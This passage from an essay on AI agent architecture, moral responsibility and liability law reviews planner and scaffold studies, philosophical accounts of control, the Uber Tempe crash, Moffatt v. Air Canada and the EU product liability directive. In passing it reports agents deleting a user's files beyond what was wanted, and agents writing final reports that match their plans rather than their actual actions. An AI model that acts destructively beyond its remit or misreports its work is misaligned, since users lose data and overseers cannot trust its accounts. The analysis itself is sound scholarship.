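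That argument works against the claim that any experience at all is enough to make satisfied desires matter. But someone could still hold that a desire matters only if the being consciously cares about what it wants, and experiencing a blank white field doesn't add that kind of caring. Veit, in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, defends the consciousness requirement against Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's arguments. *Are current AI systems capable of well-being?* (2025) argues that the leading versions of the main theories of wellbeing don't imply that current AI systems have wellbeing.

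Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think we should be careful even if AI wellbeing is unlikely. They describe a button that pays you ten dollars when you press it, but has a 10% chance of torturing a real person and a 90% chance of only making a robotic dummy jerk about. Pressing it would be wrong, and they consider it quite reasonable to be at least 10% confident that some current AI systems have wellbeing. It is harder to know how to be careful with an agent made of several parts. For example, cancelling the deletion in wiring B might frustrate the planner's desire to free space while satisfying the whole system's desire to keep the user's files.

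## Experiments on which component steers an AI agent

Premise 2 of the removal argument depends on what planners and selectors do during a run, not on whether the planner is a puppeteer, because a planner could guide an agent's steps without having any aims of its own. Researchers have measured how much different components affect an agent's results, mostly to build better agents. But a component can affect a run without guiding it, just as worn tyres can make a driver late without steering the car. A component contributes causally to a run if changing the component would change the run, but it guides the run only if it is also ready to correct the run.

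### Swapping models and scaffolds

One kind of experiment keeps the model the same and changes the scaffold. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports one with three models, four scaffolds and 15 customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. Changing only the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score by up to 0.267, or four tasks out of 15. But chance differences between runs could account for about two tasks, so the experiment is too small to show much.

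Public leaderboards contain far more runs. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, which an agent solves by changing the code so that hidden tests pass. According to *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026), one model's scores in different scaffolds typically spanned 15.6 percentage points, while different models' scores in one scaffold spanned 12.0 points. Repeat submissions of the same model in the same scaffold spanned 5.4 points. Scaffolds therefore seem to matter about as much as models.

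A different analysis of the same leaderboard gives models much more of the credit. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, treats an agent's ability as the sum of three parts:

ability = model effect + scaffold effect + pair effect

The pair effect is what a particular combination of model and scaffold gains or loses. Across 166 runs, the estimated variances were 1.66 for models, 1.19 for scaffolds and 0.29 for pairs, so models accounted for 1.66 / 3.14, or 53%, of the variation in ability. But 93 of the 111 models had run in only one scaffold, which makes it hard to tell a good model from a good scaffold. Bulut therefore repeated the analysis using only models that had run in at least two scaffolds and scaffolds that had run at least two models. These are the "crossed runs" in the table, which also includes Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out in a computer terminal.

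| Data | Runs | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all runs | 166 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, crossed runs | 35 | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all runs | 143 | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, crossed runs | 98 | 91% | 5% | 4% |

The scaffold's 14% share comes from only 35 runs, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 39%. The 8% for Terminal-Bench is more precise, with a plausible range of 4% to 14%.

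The two analyses disagree partly because one measures a range of scores and the other a share of variance. A range depends only on the best and worst scores and tends to grow with the number of entries. A share of variance depends on how diverse the models and scaffolds are. Adding an obsolete model to the leaderboard would raise the models' share without changing how any other agent works. A component that every agent has accounts for none of the variation, however much it controls, so the gate from wiring D would have a share of zero if every scaffold contained it.

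Neither analysis establishes causes, because teams choose their models and scaffolds together. Some scaffolds also work better with some models than with others. A scaffold from the software company EPAM solved 53% of the problems with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that model's best result among the crossed runs. The same scaffold solved only 26% with GPT-4o, which reached 38% to 39% in two other scaffolds.

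Overall scores can also hide what a scaffold changes. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed nearly 30,000 runs on nine benchmarks and couldn't tell whether models or scaffolds made more difference to general performance. On individual tasks, they estimated an 84% probability that scaffolds made more difference than models. Two scaffolds can therefore have similar averages while solving different tasks. Agreement between the model rankings produced with different scaffolds ranged from 0.15 to 0.85 across the benchmarks, on an index where 1 means perfect agreement.

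Premise 2 concerns the steps an agent takes during a run, which final scores don't measure. CORE-Bench, in which agents try to reproduce the results of scientific papers using the papers' code, provides some evidence about these steps. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, in the scaffold Claude Code, took 41% of its answers from the text that the unmodified code printed and 3% from looking at a figure. In another scaffold, CORE-Agent, the same model used the printed text in 21% of runs and looked at a figure in 31%.

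So scaffolds can change an agent's route as well as its chance of success. But a scaffold can change the route without steering the agent, just by making one tool easier to use than another. A large jump in scores after a change of scaffold doesn't show that the new scaffold is steering either. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* points out that a poor scaffold can hide what a model is able to do, so a minor repair can produce a large gain.

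### Upgrading the planner or the executor

A more relevant experiment for wiring B varies the planner and the executor separately. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system whose orchestrator sends subtasks to three sub-agents, which search the web, run code and read files. They used small Qwen3 models and could switch on written reasoning for the orchestrator or the sub-agents. The table shows the results for an orchestrator with 8 billion parameters on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require tools.

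| Size of sub-agents (parameters) | Orchestrator without reasoning | Orchestrator with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 7.9% | 23.0% |
| 8 billion | 12.7% | 23.0% |
| 32 billion | 13.3% | 23.6% |

With reasoning switched on in the orchestrator, the size of the sub-agents hardly mattered. Switching on reasoning only in the 8-billion-parameter sub-agents raised the score from 12.7% to just 15.8%. *OptAgent* (2026), on a system for operating buildings, reports a similar pattern across 25 combinations of model sizes, though the choice of combination mattered less when computing resources were plentiful. We can't tell from either result how today's strongest models would behave in these roles.

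The orchestrator's design allowed it to steer, because it received each sub-agent's results before deciding what to do next, but the scores don't show that it did. Reasoning made the orchestrator intervene less. The average number of turns fell from 3.6 to 2.0, and the number of tool calls from 2.7 to 1.1. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from better decisions early in the run rather than more correction later. A planner that received no results, like LangChain's first one, could also have made better early decisions.

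Upgrading a component often helps whichever component it is, so an improvement is weak evidence that the upgraded component was in charge. *IF-MAP* (2026) describes a method for ranking the agents in a workflow and then giving a top-ranked one a stronger model. For comparison, it also reports the average gain from upgrading an agent without using the ranking, which ranged from 3.0 to 9.5 points in one set of tests on six workflows.

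### Changing or removing the plan

If a planner guides an executor through a plan, changing the plan should change what the executor does. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues tested this in *From Plan to Action* (2026), using 21,120 runs of the coding agent SWE-agent with four models. The agent's normal instructions contain a four-phase plan: navigate the code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code and validate the patch. In different runs, the researchers removed the plan, left out a phase, added phases, changed the order, or repeated the plan every five steps.

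The researchers scored how closely each run followed its plan by multiplying three numbers and taking the cube root: the share of the plan's phases that the agent carried out, the share it carried out in the right order, and a number that falls below 1 if the agent adds phases of its own. For example, if an agent reproduces the bug before navigating but otherwise follows the plan, three of its four phases are in the right order, so its score is (1 × 0.75 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.91.

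The plan affected some models more than others. Without any plan, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small still followed much of the usual workflow, while two DeepSeek models mostly went straight from navigating to patching. When the plan put patching before reproduction, DeepSeek-V3 often complied, but Devstral-small still reproduced the bug first. All four models solved fewer problems without the plan, and more when the software kept repeating it. The plan influenced the runs, but habits from training could override it.

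Leaving out one phase often did more harm than removing the whole plan, but the harm didn't always come from models following a flawed plan. When the plan omitted reproduction, DeepSeek-R1 wrote badly formatted commands on 349 problems, and the errors eventually ended those runs. Changing the plan had a large effect in those runs, even though the plan wasn't steering the model.

Other failures look more like a model following a plan when it shouldn't have. Each model solved some problems only when it had no plan. In the cases that Liu and colleagues inspected, the standard plan had led the model to write a faulty test for the bug, and the model then kept revising its patch to pass that test but never succeeded.

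In that experiment, every task used the same plan, which people had written in advance. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had a model write a new plan for each task and gave the plan to a ReAct-style executor that used the same model. They tested three models on four benchmarks. Depending on the model and benchmark, the executor carried out all the planned steps in order in 12% to 68% of runs. Executors followed longer plans less often. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, they kept to 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps and 5% to 21% of plans with six or seven.

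These percentages are rough because the program that judged whether each run had followed its plan agreed only modestly with two human annotators, who agreed with each other only about as much. The measure also doesn't distinguish an executor that has lost track of its plan from one that has improved on it. If the plan sends an agent to the kitchen for a mug and the agent sees one in the hall, it should take that one, even though that departs from the plan.

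Oota and colleagues also built executors whose code enforces the structure of the plan. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash on ALFWorld, the ordinary executor succeeded on 48% of tasks, while one that divided the plan into subgoals and assigned them to workers succeeded on 84%. A version that tried several plans and chose the best result reached 92%, but it had more attempts. The same model wrote the plans in every case. A planner's control therefore depends heavily on whether the surrounding code enforces its plan or only offers it to the executor as advice.

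Studies of whether a plan guides an agent's actions have to use the log of those actions, because the agent's own account is a poor indicator of whether it kept to the plan. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared plans, logs and final reports from 5,851 real coding sessions. The reports mentioned only about one action in eleven. The further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of what it had done.

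A plan can also lose its direct influence while its effects remain. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, gave Llama-3.1-70B the same history of actions and observations twice, once with its plan and once without, and compared the network's internal states just before it chose an action. On a measure where 0 means that two states point in the same direction, the difference was 0.453 at the first action after the plan and 0.110 at the second.

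This doesn't show that the model had forgotten the plan, because both histories contained what the plan had already led the agent to do, including any thoughts that repeated parts of it. If the plan sent the agent to the kitchen, the agent is in the kitchen in both histories. The result doesn't apply to every model, since the difference grew over time in a Qwen3 model. But it illustrates how a plan can shape a whole run through its early effects, without anything remaining to correct later steps.

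An advisor that watches the run comes closer to guiding it. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) describes a system in which an advisor model follows a coding agent's progress and sends it advice. In one case, the advisor correctly identified all five changes the program needed. The agent made some of them, later undid a correct one, and submitted an incomplete fix. Frankfurt's account of guidance requires being prepared to intervene and being in a position to do so effectively, and the advisor met only the first condition.

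Measuring how often an agent recovers is better than counting its departures from a plan. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) compares an agent that planned everything in advance with one that chose each step as it went. After leaving the route a human had taken through the same task, the agent that planned in advance returned to it 31% of the time, and the step-by-step agent 36%. The gap is small, and a different route may be just as good as the human's. Still, a test of guidance has to look for this kind of correction and record which component made it.

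### Plans inside a single network

The coding models that followed a familiar workflow without being given one had evidently learned it in training. Two studies from 2025 found plans directly in a network's internal activity and changed them.

The earlier example in which Claude planned to rhyme "rabbit" with "grab it" comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic altered this plan in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit", another possible ending represented in its activity. When they inserted "green" instead, it wrote a line that led sensibly to "green" but no longer rhymed.

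After the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model still ended the line with a rhyming word. Their interference explains why "rabbit" disappeared but not why another rhyme replaced it, so this is the kind of compensating adjustment that Frankfurt called purposive. After the insertion, the model followed the altered plan at the expense of the rhyme, and nothing corrected the ending. The planned word therefore steered the line, but nothing reliably checked whether the plan was good. The experiment used an old model and a very short task, and the researchers' tracing method captures only part of what happens in the network.

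The other study, *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025), examined a network that had learned to play Sokoban by trial and error, without being given the rules or a search program. In this puzzle game, the player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get one stuck. The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict from the network's activity, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. Together, these predictions formed routes that the network had not yet carried out.

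To test whether the network used these routes, the researchers chose levels with a short route and a long one, and altered the network's activity so that it represented the long one. The player then usually took the long route. This is much better evidence than the classifiers alone, because a network can contain information that it doesn't use. The network also receives the current board at every move and can revise its route if the original is blocked. Its internal planner is therefore a better candidate for guidance than a program that writes a list and shuts down. However, a small network in a grid game is little evidence of how common such planners are in language models.

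These findings matter to the removal argument because a planner need not be a separate program. Wiring A has no planner in its code, but the model may still settle several steps in advance and then carry them out. In Oota and colleagues' experiment, the planner and executor were separate calls to one network, and much the same internal machinery may have done both jobs. The way the code is divided can therefore differ from the way the functions are divided. Suppose an engineer copied the Sokoban network's route-finding into another program, which sent the same routes back at the same moments. The code would then contain a separate planner, but the player would make the same moves for the same reasons. If the player controlled its moves before the change, it is hard to see how the copying could have removed that control.

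### Tracing a failure to a component

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested whether language models could identify the agent and step responsible for a failure in a system with several agents. They collected failures from 127 such systems in a dataset called Who&When. Human annotators marked the responsible agent and the decisive error, defined as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The best accuracy the models achieved from reading the logs was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step.

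Later in 2025, *Abduct, Act, Predict* improved on this by having a model infer the causes of a failure, propose a correction and predict what would have followed. It found the right step in 47.5% of failures in automatically generated systems and 29.3% of failures in hand-built ones. *IF-MAP* still used both methods as baselines in October 2026. These percentages come from 2025 models, so stronger models may well do better with the same methods.

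Even perfect accuracy wouldn't show which component was guiding the run, because the definition is biased towards whichever component acts first. Suppose that in wiring B the planner lists the folder for deletion, and the executor sees last week's work in it but deletes it anyway. Correcting either step would have saved the folder, but under the definition the planner is responsible because its step came earlier. If this is LangChain's first version, though, only the executor could have noticed the problem and stopped.

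Rerunning a task with one step changed gives better evidence than reading its log, because it directly tests whether that step made a difference. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces a step in a failed run, executes the later steps again and checks whether the task now succeeds. But language models can behave differently each time, so the second run might have succeeded even with the original step. For this reason, *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* recommends repeated pairs of runs, with and without an intervention, to estimate how much the intervention changes the chance of success.

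It is also possible to ask why an agent took a step when nothing has obviously failed. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, reveal the history of a run to the model one piece at a time and measure how likely the model is to take the step it eventually took. If p_i is that probability after piece i, the piece's score is

g_i = ln p_i − ln p_{i−1}

In an invented example, the delete command has a probability of 2% after the user's request, 3% after the agent lists the disk's contents, and 60% after the plan arrives. The listing scores ln(3/2), or 0.4, and the plan scores ln(60/3), or 3.0. A further stage removes sentences from the highest-scoring pieces to find which sentences mattered.

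In one of Qian and colleagues' examples, a financial assistant instructed to be extremely frugal recommends a $1,000 chair. The method gives the highest score to an earlier message in which the user said an expensive laptop had paid for itself. That message is a plausible explanation, but the researchers tested the method on only eight runs, which they had constructed themselves, so it is too early to say how often it would be right about real agents.

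The scores also depend on the order in which information arrives. If the user had already asked for the folder to be deleted, the plan might add almost nothing to the probability of the command and score close to zero, even if the plan alone would have been enough to produce the deletion. A high score shows only that the plan made the command likely, not that the planner would have withdrawn it if the folder had turned out to contain last week's work.

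Researchers could test that by reversing *CausalFlow*'s procedure, which repairs a step in a failed run. They could insert a mistake into a successful run and record which component, if any, corrects it.

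## Who is responsible for a step the planner chose

Even if an engineer could always find the component that should have corrected a mistake, that wouldn't settle who is to blame for it. When a smoke alarm doesn't go off because nobody replaced its battery, the alarm failed, but people blame the landlord. Being morally responsible for something means being a fair target of praise or blame for it, and most philosophers think this requires some kind of control.

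### Guidance control

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave an influential account of that control in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). In Frankfurt's story, Jones can't avoid doing what Black wants, but he is responsible for what he does as long as Black never intervenes. Fischer and Ravizza concluded that responsibility requires only what they called guidance control, not the power to do something else, which they called regulative control. Someone has guidance control over an act if the mechanism that leads to it, meaning a process such as deliberation or habit, is her own and responds to reasons. This requires more than guidance in Frankfurt's sense, because a spider guides its legs in that sense but isn't held responsible for moving them.

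We test whether a mechanism responds to reasons by keeping the mechanism the same and varying the reasons. It must let the person recognise reasons in an understandable pattern, and some of those reasons must be moral. Someone who thinks a $1,000 ticket price is a good reason to stay at home, but that a $2,000 price isn't, shows no such pattern. The mechanism must also lead the person to act on a good reason in at least one possible situation. Alfred Mele objected that this last requirement is too weak. He imagined a man so afraid of going outdoors that he misses his daughter's wedding next door, although he would leave if his house were on fire. The man responds to one reason, but it seems harsh to hold him responsible for missing the wedding.

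A person makes a mechanism her own by taking responsibility for it. She sees her choices as affecting the world, accepts that others may fairly praise or blame her for those choices, and bases both views on evidence. This usually happens gradually as she grows up.

Suppose the agent in wiring B is the whole system. A capable planner seems to respond to reasons. If it learns, before writing the list, that the folder contains last week's work, it will probably leave the folder off. But the process that led to the deletion also includes the connections between the components. An orchestrator that reads reports can respond to new reasons throughout the run, whereas once LangChain's first planner had written its list, only the executor could respond to them.

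It is harder to establish that the planner is the system's own mechanism. The system could easily write that it accepts blame for its planner's choices, but Hao and Ho's experiments showed that a little training can change what a model says about itself. Children also learn to accept blame through training, but a child has seen her own choices break things and upset people, which gives her evidence for the view of herself that she is learning. A planner might have comparable evidence if it keeps a record of how its plans turned out, but it has none if it keeps nothing from one job to the next.

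If the agent is only the executor, the planner isn't the agent's own mechanism, but that wouldn't necessarily excuse the agent. An employee who shreds files on her manager's orders is responsible for obeying if she could see why she shouldn't. The relevant mechanism is the process the executor uses to read an instruction and decide to comply. An executor that would stop only for a special alarm is much like Mele's frightened man.

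In wiring C, the mechanism includes both the model and the scorer, so it responds better to the reasons for keeping the folder if the scorer checks the folder's contents. The scorer that the storage company trained to keep disk use low responds to reasons, but they are the company's reasons. It would be odd to say that the model had made this scorer its own, since the model may not even have information about what the scorer rewards.

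The gate in wiring D fails the first condition because it substitutes a deletion no matter what the folder contains. Making the gate part of the system wouldn't change this, just as a reflex doesn't become blameworthy by being part of someone's body.

Fischer and Ravizza allow us to trace responsibility to an earlier time. A drunk driver may be unable to respond to reasons when he hits someone, but he is responsible because he could respond to them when he decided to drink. In wiring D, we can trace responsibility to the person who wrote the rule, who could have considered what a substituted deletion might destroy.

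### Plum's other three cases

Pereboom's story of Professor Plum is the first of four cases that he uses to argue against accounts like Fischer and Ravizza's. As Buckareff sets them out, Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons in every case, and his decision comes from a mechanism that responds to reasons. He also meets three other well-known conditions for responsibility. The cases differ in what made him reason selfishly:

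1. Neuroscientists press a button just before he deliberates.
2. Neuroscientists created him and programmed him to reason selfishly much of the time, but they don't interfere afterwards.
3. Strict training at home and in his community gave him the same tendency.
4. He is an ordinary human being in a world where earlier causes determine everything that happens.

Pereboom argues that Plum isn't responsible in the first case, and that no difference between one case and the next could make him responsible. It follows that he isn't responsible in the fourth case either, and neither is anyone else if earlier causes determine everything people do.

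Some philosophers reply that Plum is responsible even in the first case. Others look for a relevant difference between the cases. Buckareff, for example, denies that the manipulated Plum makes a decision. Someone who accepts guidance control could say that the button created a selfish mechanism that Plum had no chance to make his own. That reply is less convincing in the second case, where Plum may have lived with his programmed character for years and come to accept blame for what it led him to do.

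A developer who trains a planner is more like the neuroscientists in the second case than those in the first, because she shapes how it will reason and then leaves it to work. If Pereboom is right, the planner isn't responsible for the deletion. But his argument gives us no reason to blame the developer instead, because her character and choices may also have causes she didn't control.

Pereboom accepts that consequence. He rejects only the kind of responsibility that would make wrongdoers deserve to suffer. He thinks we can still call on people to answer for their behaviour in order to protect others, repair relationships and help wrongdoers improve. After the deletion, the developer could pay for the loss and retrain the planner even if no one deserved punishment.

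### Responsibility gaps

Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines can leave nobody responsible for the harm they cause. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer decides what it will do and explains how to use it, so either the manufacturer or a careless operator can be at fault. But a machine that keeps learning changes the rules it acts on. Matthias thought it would be unfair to hold the manufacturer or the operator responsible if neither can predict or control the machine's behaviour. He called this a responsibility gap and thought we must either give up such machines or accept that the usual ways of assigning responsibility don't cover them.

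Most current language models don't retrain themselves while they work, but a version of the argument still applies to them because it is very hard to predict which steps an agent will take on a new task.

The main reply is that people can have enough control to be responsible without being able to predict each step. A man who owns an aggressive dog may not know which visitor it will bite, but he can keep it on a lead. Developers choose which tools an agent has and when it must ask for permission, and the companies that deploy it choose which files it can reach. If the delete command in wiring B had kept deleted files in a bin for 30 days, the user would have recovered her folder, even though nobody had predicted that the planner would choose that command. The philosopher Deborah Johnson argued in 2015 that whether a responsibility gap arises depends on the arrangements people make, not on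 the technology alone.

This reply works well for the deleted folder, because everyone who builds such agents now has good reason to expect that the agents will sometimes delete the wrong thing. It is weaker for kinds of harm that nobody had reason to expect.

A gap can also arise because many people are involved. One company might supply the planner, another the executor and a third the gate, and each might have been reasonably careful even though the combination was dangerous. A separate planner may make this problem worse by adding another supplier, but it can also reduce it by producing a written plan that people can check before any step runs. A company that could have read the plan but didn't has less of an excuse than one that could only see the commands as they ran.

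### The crash in Tempe

Courts and prosecutors can pursue the people and companies behind software without settling whether the software itself can be responsible. On 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The table shows the main events that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

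| Seconds before impact | What the system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected the woman, and the software classed her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The software reclassed her as an unknown object and predicted that she would stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | It switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" |
| 2.6 | It classed her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It classed her as an unknown object again, partly in the car's lane, and planned a path around her |
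| 1.2 | It classed her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognised an emergency and began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | The delay ended, and the system sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator took the steering wheel |

The software never classed the woman as a pedestrian, because its designers hadn't accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Whenever it changed its classification, it also discarded its record of where she had been, so it predicted her path very badly, even though it had tracked her for more than four seconds before it detected an emergency.

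The delay, which Uber called "action suppression", worked like a gate. When only very hard braking could prevent a collision, the software held off braking for one second while it verified the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator was supposed to intervene. The software didn't warn her that the delay had begun. Uber said it added the delay because false alarms might make the car brake violently. The car travelled about 60 feet during that second. If the software then calculated that its strongest permitted braking couldn't prevent the collision, it was designed to slow the car only gradually, even though harder braking could have reduced the force of the impact.

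Uber had also set its software to switch off Volvo's built-in emergency braking, one of the two systems that could have stopped the car. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and because the car had no selector to determine which command the brakes should follow if both systems sent one. After the crash, Uber's engineers changed the radar frequencies and worked with Volvo to set which system's commands the brakes would prioritize.

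Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. In the actual crash, the car was travelling at 39 miles per hour. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done worse.

The operator's phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Recordings showed that for 34% of the time the car was moving, she was looking down towards where investigators believed she had put the phone. The NTSB concluded that she would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the impact if she had been paying attention, and it named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also criticised Uber for assessing risks badly, supervising operators poorly and doing too little about people's tendency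 to stop watching a machine that usually works. Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one a few months earlier, and investigators found no evidence that it had checked any recordings of this operator before the crash.

The NTSB doesn't decide who is legally at fault. In 2019 a prosecutor said there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. Uber settled with members of the woman's family soon after the crash.

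Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who takes the blame for a system they had little power to control. The operator only partly fits this description. She had a clear view of the road and could have taken over at any time. But Uber had designed a job in which people predictably lose concentration, and had made her the main protection against its software's mistakes. Her responsibility doesn't reduce Uber's, since two parties can each be fully to blame for the same death.

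### A chatbot's mistake about an airline ticket

A much smaller case raised the question of responsibility more directly. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot answered that passengers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the date on their ticket, even if they had already travelled. But the chatbot linked to another page on the website that excluded applications after travel. Moffatt paid full fare, applied afterwards and got no refund.

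In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian small-claims case decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to suggest, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It called the argument remarkable and replied that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website". It ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars in damages, interest and fees.

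The tribunal found Air Canada liable because the airline owed its customers reasonable care and hadn't taken enough care to make the chatbot accurate. An airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have won. The tribunal didn't need to know how the chatbot worked, and Air Canada hadn't explained it. The result would presumably have been the same whether a language model had written the answer or a selector had picked it from a list. Small-claims decisions like this one don't bind other courts.

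A 2025 California law, AB 316, has since limited a similar defence. According to Yiheng Yao's *Acting with AI* (2026), the law stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability simply by arguing that the system acted autonomously. (This is not the Yao who introduced ReAct.) Courts still have to decide how to divide liability between the user and the companies that built the system.

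### Defective software in the European Union

Moffatt had to show that Air Canada had been careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) removes that requirement for some kinds of harm, so a manufacturer whose defective product causes such harm has to compensate the victim even if it took every reasonable precaution. The directive's definition of a product includes software. Its introductory text, reproduced in Lexaris' *Monitoring Gesetzessammlung*, adds that this applies whether the software runs on the user's device or in the cloud, and that companies providing AI systems count as manufacturers.

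A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including any ability the product has to keep learning and how it may interact with other products. If the product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, they must also consider whether it failed to do so. A company that sells a safety gate for AI agents could therefore face a claim if the gate lets a dangerous command through.

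The rules on components apply to planners and selectors. Suppose a company sells a disk-cleaning agent and gets the planner from a supplier. If a defect in the planner makes the whole agent defective, both the company and the supplier are liable, and the user can claim the full amount from either. Whichever pays can then try to recover some of the money from the other.

The user therefore doesn't have to establish which component made the mistake, which could be difficult, since language models often failed to identify the decisive step in Zhang and colleagues' tests. She must still prove that the agent was defective and that the defect caused her loss. But courts can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and they must presume that the agent was defective if the company refuses. They must also presume a defect or a causal link if the user shows that it is likely and technical complexity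 makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

A component's supplier isn't liable if it proves that the defect was due to the finished product's design or the manufacturer's instructions. If the company connected a good planner in a way that never gave it the results of its steps, as in LangChain's first version, the planner's supplier could argue that the company created the defect, and the company would remain liable.

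Matthias's concern about unpredictable machines corresponds roughly to another defence in the directive. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge that existed while the manufacturer controlled the product. This is much harder than proving that the manufacturer didn't predict a particular deletion. Since developers already have many reports of agents deleting files, a manufacturer could hardly argue that this kind of defect was impossible to discover. Member states can keep existing laws that don't allow this defence, or exclude it for specific kinds of products.

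The directive lets people claim only for death, injury, damage to most property, and the destruction of data that they don't use professionally. Family photographs would qualify, but the week's work that Guillemot lost probably wouldn't. The directive also doesn't cover money that an agent loses for its user, such as in a bad trade. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) discusses this limit in connection with JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses that its AI agent causes. Contracts can't exclude liability for damage that the directive covers, but that ban doesn't apply to these financial losses. In October 2026, Stanciuc reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that EU lawmakers were divided over whether to bring back separate liability rules for AI.

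Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies only to products that reach the market after 8 December. Many states left this late. *EU Product Liability Directive*, a survey by the law firm Reed Smith, lists Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished and twelve others, including Germany, as having drafts. Germany passed its law on 8 October and published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), so at least four of the 27 states had finished. In Austria, the justice ministry's draft reached parliament only on 23 October, and by 4 December the government still hadn't introduced a bill.

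A state's delay in writing the directive into national law could matter to users, because until then they generally can't rely on it in a lawsuit against a private company. An Austrian who lost her photographs might have to sue under the country's 1988 law, and Januschewsky notes that it was unclear whether that law covered software as a product. Nicolas (2026) explains in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that Germany's new law will let someone in her position claim for the lost data.

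### Dividing liability by shared plans

Product liability law gives little guidance on how to divide a loss when the user's instructions and the agent's design both contributed to it. Yao proposes a way to do this under American law, based on the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of plans.

Bratman argued in 1987 that plans are commitments, not just predictions of what someone will do or lists of what she wants. They settle some questions in advance and shape how she answers others. Someone who plans to visit her sister on Saturday has to work out how to get there, and she shouldn't agree to be somewhere else that day. Her plans should be consistent with one another and with her beliefs, and stable enough for her to rely on, but she should be willing to revise them if she learns that her sister is ill. Similarly, a plan to free disk space without losing anything useful should lead an agent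 to look for ways to free space, and should rule out deleting last week's work.

Bratman later extended the theory to people who act together. When two people paint a house together, each intends that they do so, and their individual plans are compatible, so one doesn't plan to paint the front door red while the other plans to paint it green. They also adjust to what the other does, stay committed to the job and know all this about each other. Yao claims that AI agents behave enough like planning partners for people to trust them, without claiming that they share plans in this full sense. Yao also claims that harm often occurs where the agent's behaviour no longer fits the user's plan.

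Yao compares four relationships between a user and an AI system to situations that courts already deal with:

| Relationship | Legal comparison | Who is likely to be liable |
|---|---|---|
| The user controls each step | An ordinary tool | The manufacturer, if the tool is defective or lacks a proper warning |
| The user sets the goal and the agent chooses the means | A client and an independent contractor | The developer or deployer, unless the user controlled or approved the harmful means |
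| The AI recommends and the user acts | A professional relying on a consultant | The user, if she ignored warnings to check; the developer, if the system hid its uncertainty |
| The agent starts pursuing a goal nobody gave it | An employee who abandons her duties for her own purposes | The developer |

The relationship can change during a run, so Yao would have courts classify the harmful step rather than the whole incident. Courts would look in the log for the user's overall goal and a chain of subgoals connecting it to the step. They would also ask whether the agent had permission for the step and, if the step was high-risk, such as one the agent couldn't reverse, whether it asked for confirmation first.

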